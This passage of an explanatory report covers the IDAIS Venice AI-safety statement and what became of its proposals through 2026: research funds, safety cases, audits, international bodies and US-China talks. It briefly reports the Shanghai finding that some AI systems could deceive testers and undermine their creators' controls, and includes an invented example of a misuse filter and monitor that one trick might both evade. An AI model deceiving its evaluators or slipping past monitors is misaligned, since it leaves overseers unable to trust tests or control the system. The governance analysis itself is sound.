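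The published texts differ on how large the funds should become. In the text Gardels printed, they eventually reach "a third of AI research and development". In the official English text, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, and the official Chinese translation has the equivalent phrase. The official wording should take precedence. The version Gardels printed may be an earlier draft, since it also differs in a few other places.

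At Ditchley Park and in Beijing, the participants had already asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and had asked governments for a similar commitment. The Venice wording is easier to agree to than those requests, but harder to enforce. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI and a signatory of all three statements, publicly supported a lower minimum of 10% or 15% in March 2024.

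The statement is also inconsistent about who should pay. Its summary calls for money from many governments and philanthropists to keep the research independent, while the detailed section adds corporations. Company money could make the funds much larger, but the researchers would then be checking the claims of some of their donors.

### An illustration: one model from registration to shutdown

The following example and all its numbers are invented. Its steps come from the Venice statement, except for the timing of registration, which follows the Beijing statement.

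A company registers a planned training run with its national authority because the run is large enough to require it. Partway through training, the company tests whether the model can break into 20 simulated company networks without human help. The model breaks into 8, which is above the early-warning threshold of 5. The company informs the authority, which requires a safety case before training may continue.

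In the safety case, the company accepts that the model could help attackers and relies on two safeguards. A filter blocks dangerous requests, and a monitoring system catches attacks that get past the filter. The company expects 10,000 attempts at misuse a year. It estimates that the filter fails once in 1,000 attempts, and that the monitor then misses one attack in 50:

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years

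Independent experts find a weakness in the calculation. A trick that fools the filter may well fool the monitor too, so the monitor could miss half of those attacks instead of one in 50. That would mean five successful attacks a year. The experts approve the model only for a small group of vetted customers, which cuts the expected number of attempts to 100 a year. Even with the pessimistic assumption about the monitor, the estimate falls to 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. The company finishes training, auditors confirm that the safeguards work as described, and the model goes on sale.

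Six months later, a customer connects the model to the control system of a power station. The safety case depended on nobody doing this. An automated check detects the change and shuts the model down safely. The company reports the incident, and the national authority warns its counterparts abroad through the international body, in case one of their power companies has done the same.

### What the statement leaves open

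The experts in this example accepted one successful attack every 20 years, but the signatories set no acceptable rate for a real panel to use. The official text calls for a "quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and the version in Gardels's article calls for a "low probability of harm". An acceptable rate would presumably be much lower for a pandemic than for a cyberattack on a single company, so one number could not cover all five red lines.

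The statement also leaves unclear who would set the early-warning thresholds. The signatories wrote that "we" should set them, after building more scientific consensus. They suggested that the international body could help set verification standards, but did not explicitly give it a role in setting thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes a definition of a safety case from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio. Under that definition, the regulator sets the maximum risk levels. If each national regulator chose its own levels, developers might move to the most lenient country. The Venice signatories wanted national frameworks to be comparable and countries to recognise each other's, but did not explain how to settle disagreements.

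Another gap is that the Venice statement does not mention open-source copies or modified versions of models, which the participants at Ditchley Park had wanted registration to cover. An automatic shutdown works while the developer controls the model, but someone running a downloaded copy might be able to remove it.

Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* called the statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. The criticism is only partly fair about what the risks are. The text names loss of human control and malicious use, and it refers to the Beijing red lines, which are more specific, although readers have to look up the Beijing statement to find them. The criticism is right about how the risks might come about, because neither document describes step by step how a model that crossed a line would cause a catastrophe.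 Without knowing those steps, it is hard to decide where a warning threshold belongs.

Futurism also noted that nobody had said whether the new body would be part of the United Nations. A harder problem is how it would penalise a country that broke the rules. The only example in the Venice statement is restricting market access. In Beijing, the scientists had proposed that an international audit decide whether a country's rules were good enough, but the Venice statement does not say who would decide. Restricting market access would also be least effective against the United States and China, whose developers have large markets at home.

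Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who did not attend, told Tobin that each country fears the other will "zoom ahead" if it slows down for safety. Bengio pointed to the Cold War, when talks between American and Soviet scientists helped avert nuclear catastrophe. The signatories also noted that trusted verification methods had allowed rival states to make agreements before. For AI, many of those methods still needed research, so the penalties in the first proposal depended on the success of the third.

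## What became of the Venice proposals, 2024–2026

The Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good but did not define the term. In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning that using it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can withhold it. A stable climate is the usual example. Ocean fish are rival because a fish that one fleet catches is gone, and a satellite network is excludable because its operator can refuse customers.

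*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compared AI safety with this definition in March 2025. One co-author, Robert Trager, had signed the Venice statement, so the report was sympathetic, but it raised serious objections.

### Why each country pays too little

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has ten equal countries and four available safety research projects. Each project costs $1 billion, and the most useful comes first.

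| Project | Damage prevented in each country | Damage prevented worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Second | $0.8 billion | $8 billion |
| Third | $0.3 billion | $3 billion |
| Fourth | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion |

A country that considers only its own interests will pay for the first project and stop, because the second would cost it $1 billion and save it only $0.8 billion. For the world as a whole, the first three projects are worth funding and would bring a net gain of $28 billion, compared with $19 billion from the first alone.

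If the ten countries split the cost of three projects, each pays $300 million and avoids $3.1 billion of damage. But any one of them would do better by letting the other nine pay. Economists call this free-riding, and if enough countries try it, even the first project may go unfunded. Companies face the same temptation, since they bear the cost of their safety work while everyone shares the benefit.

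A country large enough to face half the world's damage, however, would pay for all three projects by itself, because even the third would save it $1.5 billion. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety this way, though they warn that countries acting alone could still drive each other into a race.

More money does not solve every version of the problem. If nine countries eliminate the chance that a dangerous model escapes from their territory and the tenth leaves it at 5%, all ten still face a 5% risk. The Venice proposal for minimum rules everywhere addresses this dependence on the country with the weakest safeguards, while the proposed research funds address the shortage of money.

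### What fits the definition

Preventing a catastrophe best fits the definition of a global public good. If nobody releases an engineered pandemic, every country benefits, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Published safety research also fits, because any number of laboratories can use the same paper.

A safety method that a company keeps secret does not fit the definition of a public good, because the company can exclude others from using it. Computing power, research money and specialists are both excludable and rival. A researcher working full-time in London, for example, is not available in Beijing.

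The hardest methods to share are those that also help to build stronger systems. Advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help developers find dangerous behaviour but also improve the model. A country that shares such a method can still use it, but loses the advantage it had over the country that receives it. Blomquist and colleagues put much research on alignment and reliability in this group. They think incident procedures, test protocols, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities, and therefore easier to share.

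In the Venice statement, IDAIS asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. This is feasible for incident procedures but much harder for alignment research, where a government may not be able to share the safety benefits without also sharing gains in capability.

### Objections to the phrase

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global responsibility excuses the few companies and states that create most of the risk. This concern applies more to the Venice statement's title than to its text, which places most duties on developers and their governments.

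Poorer countries may instead complain that they have little say over advanced AI and that safety rules could slow their access to it. Climate negotiators answered the same objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries do more. The Venice statement has no equivalent. Some critics also reject the economic framing itself. In the case of Covid-19 vaccines, they argued that it treats the state as a repairer of markets and draws attention away from unequal access.

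The report also warns of "safety-washing", in which developers present work on capabilities as work on safety. Its research agenda therefore includes ways to measure the difference. It also covers verification methods that protect secrets, funding arrangements that discourage free-riding, and how far the public-good framing has led anyone to act.

### Shanghai and London

The scientists met twice more, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 to discuss deception and loss of control, and at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026 to discuss attacks that AI makes easier. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Trager's Oxford institute as co-host of the London meeting.

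| | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Loss of control and malicious use | Deception and loss of control | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |
| International arrangements | A body for national safety authorities | A body to coordinate standards and verify red lines | Agreements among leading AI countries |
| Duties of developers | A safety case above a capability threshold | Safety evaluations, attempts to break the model, monitoring | Testing, delayed release and restricted access above a threshold |
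| Research | Large global funds | Systems that are safe by design | Better safeguards and defences |

The scientists had written in Venice about what advanced AI might do, but in Shanghai they stated that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls. This behavior makes a safety case harder to write, because a developer cannot fully rely on tests of a model that may be deceiving the testers. That difficulty also explains the new emphasis on building systems that are safe from the start.

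The London statement departs further from Venice. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in full, and the text doesn't use the terms "global public good", "red lines" or "safety case". The signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was now likely, so much of their advice is about limiting it by repairing critical systems, giving trusted defenders early access to models, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

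The London signatories kept the Venice idea of a capability threshold and made it firmer. The Venice proposal was that states "could" require expert approval of a safety case. In London, the signatories wanted thresholds for cyber capabilities written into a legal compact, so that a model above them would face testing and a delayed release.

The London signatories also addressed models that anyone can download, which the Venice text had not mentioned. Because nobody can recall such a model after release, they proposed removing dangerous biological material from the training data, while admitting that this would only slow the spread of the knowledge.

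### The international body

No body like the one in the Venice statement existed by December 2026. Governments had created parts of it separately.

The first part came two months after Venice, when ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Most institutes test models and do research but cannot give orders to companies. China was not a founding member, and set up its own institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

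The United Nations has the broadest membership. On 7 July 2026, its Global Dialogue on AI Governance held a session of almost three hours on safe and trustworthy AI, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The dialogue is a forum for discussion that does not register models and cannot penalise a country.

The United States and China have come closest to answering Gillian Hadfield's question in Venice about whom to call. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). China's one-page statement gave few details.

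In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary as saying the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the Venice proposals, which did not cover military use, but the report mentions no way for either country to check that the other is complying.

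An incident channel is a small part of what the scientists wanted, since it covers only two countries and sets no minimum rules. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks should stay limited to exchanging technical practices, without negotiated commitments. They point out that an earlier round in Geneva stalled in 2024. Their approach is more likely to keep both governments talking, but it excludes the incentives and penalties that the Venice signatories suggested.

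### Safety cases and audits

Outside audits have advanced further, at least on paper. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

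On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord is not binding. Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) adds that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The Venice signatories had wanted states to make audits compulsory and guarantee auditors broad access. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and contracts that the companies have yet to sign or publish will determine whether that auditor can do more than read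 what the company provides. None of the four deadlines requires a safety case.

The EU has moved closer to the Venice model. Under its AI Act, developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out how to comply. Developers who follow it justify to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. This justification is close to a safety case, although the office does not have to approve it before the model is released. The EU is still an exception. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that risk management practices were becoming legal requirements in only a small number of places, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

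### Research money

The funds have made the least progress. Spending is far below both the third of AI research and development in Gardels's version of the statement and the "significant fraction" in the official text.

The scale of safety spending is clear enough, but an exact comparison is impossible because there is no reliable world total. Companies rarely report it separately, and safety and capabilities work overlap, so two accountants could classify the same project differently. One of the nearest equivalents to the Venice funds is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, foundations and companies. That would be a third of a £45 million research budget, while a single leading AI company spends billions a year.

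Scientists have made more progress on deciding what to study. Singapore held conferences on safety research priorities in April 2025 and May 2026. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents the results of the second. It lists research problems to encourage public and private investment, but does not set up a fund.

### Did the dialogues cause any of this?

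Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the four conveners, has said that governments, including China's, used the dialogues' statements as references. He may well be right, since the scientists presented their Beijing statement to senior Chinese officials, and IDAIS reports that they did the same in Shanghai. But Zhang has an interest in the dialogues appearing influential, and his claim needs support from an official or a government document.

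The Chinese documents so far show no link to the Venice proposals. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements that favour cooperation. MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, chose them to show that China is willing to negotiate. None of the quoted passages mentions the dialogues, though some resemble the Venice proposals. In July 2026, for example, Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems that would keep AI under human control.

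However, Chinese officials were using this language before the scientists' first dialogue, which IDAIS dates to 31 October 2023. China's UN ambassador asked for risk warning and response mechanisms in July 2023, and on 20 October the foreign ministry backed discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The call for human control is older still. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found it in ethical norms that a Chinese ministry's expert committee issued in September 2021.

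The better evidence for influence is that some scientists from the dialogues also did official work. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed the Venice statement and are among the leaders of the Chinese safety institute founded five months later. Yoshua Bengio helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. These scientists had the chance to carry ideas from the dialogues into that work, and may have done so. But they already held many of the same views, so the institute and the code might look much the same if nobody had gone to Venice.

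Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He credits Pugwash with influencing several arms treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pugwash is the best precedent for such unofficial diplomacy, but Gardels may not be impartial, because he edits the magazine of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting.

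The comparison suggests that some patience is warranted. The test ban came in 1963, six years after the first Pugwash conference and one year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments. The AI dialogues are three years old. The treaty also shows why the Venice scientists cared so much about verification. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. AI training is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, and private companies do most of it.

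Other unofficial talks could also share any credit for the September channel. Brookings, an American think tank, has worked on AI and national security between the United States and China for seven years, its participants say in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). If unofficial talks did help to produce the channel, it would be difficult to say which ones.

Agreement among scientists has not stopped their governments from drifting apart. Fu Ying, who signed the Venice statement, says in Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* that Chinese scientists broadly agree with their foreign colleagues about safety. Yet Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the divide between the United States and China was widening by mid-2026. Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel noted in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that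 Chinese state media had accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.
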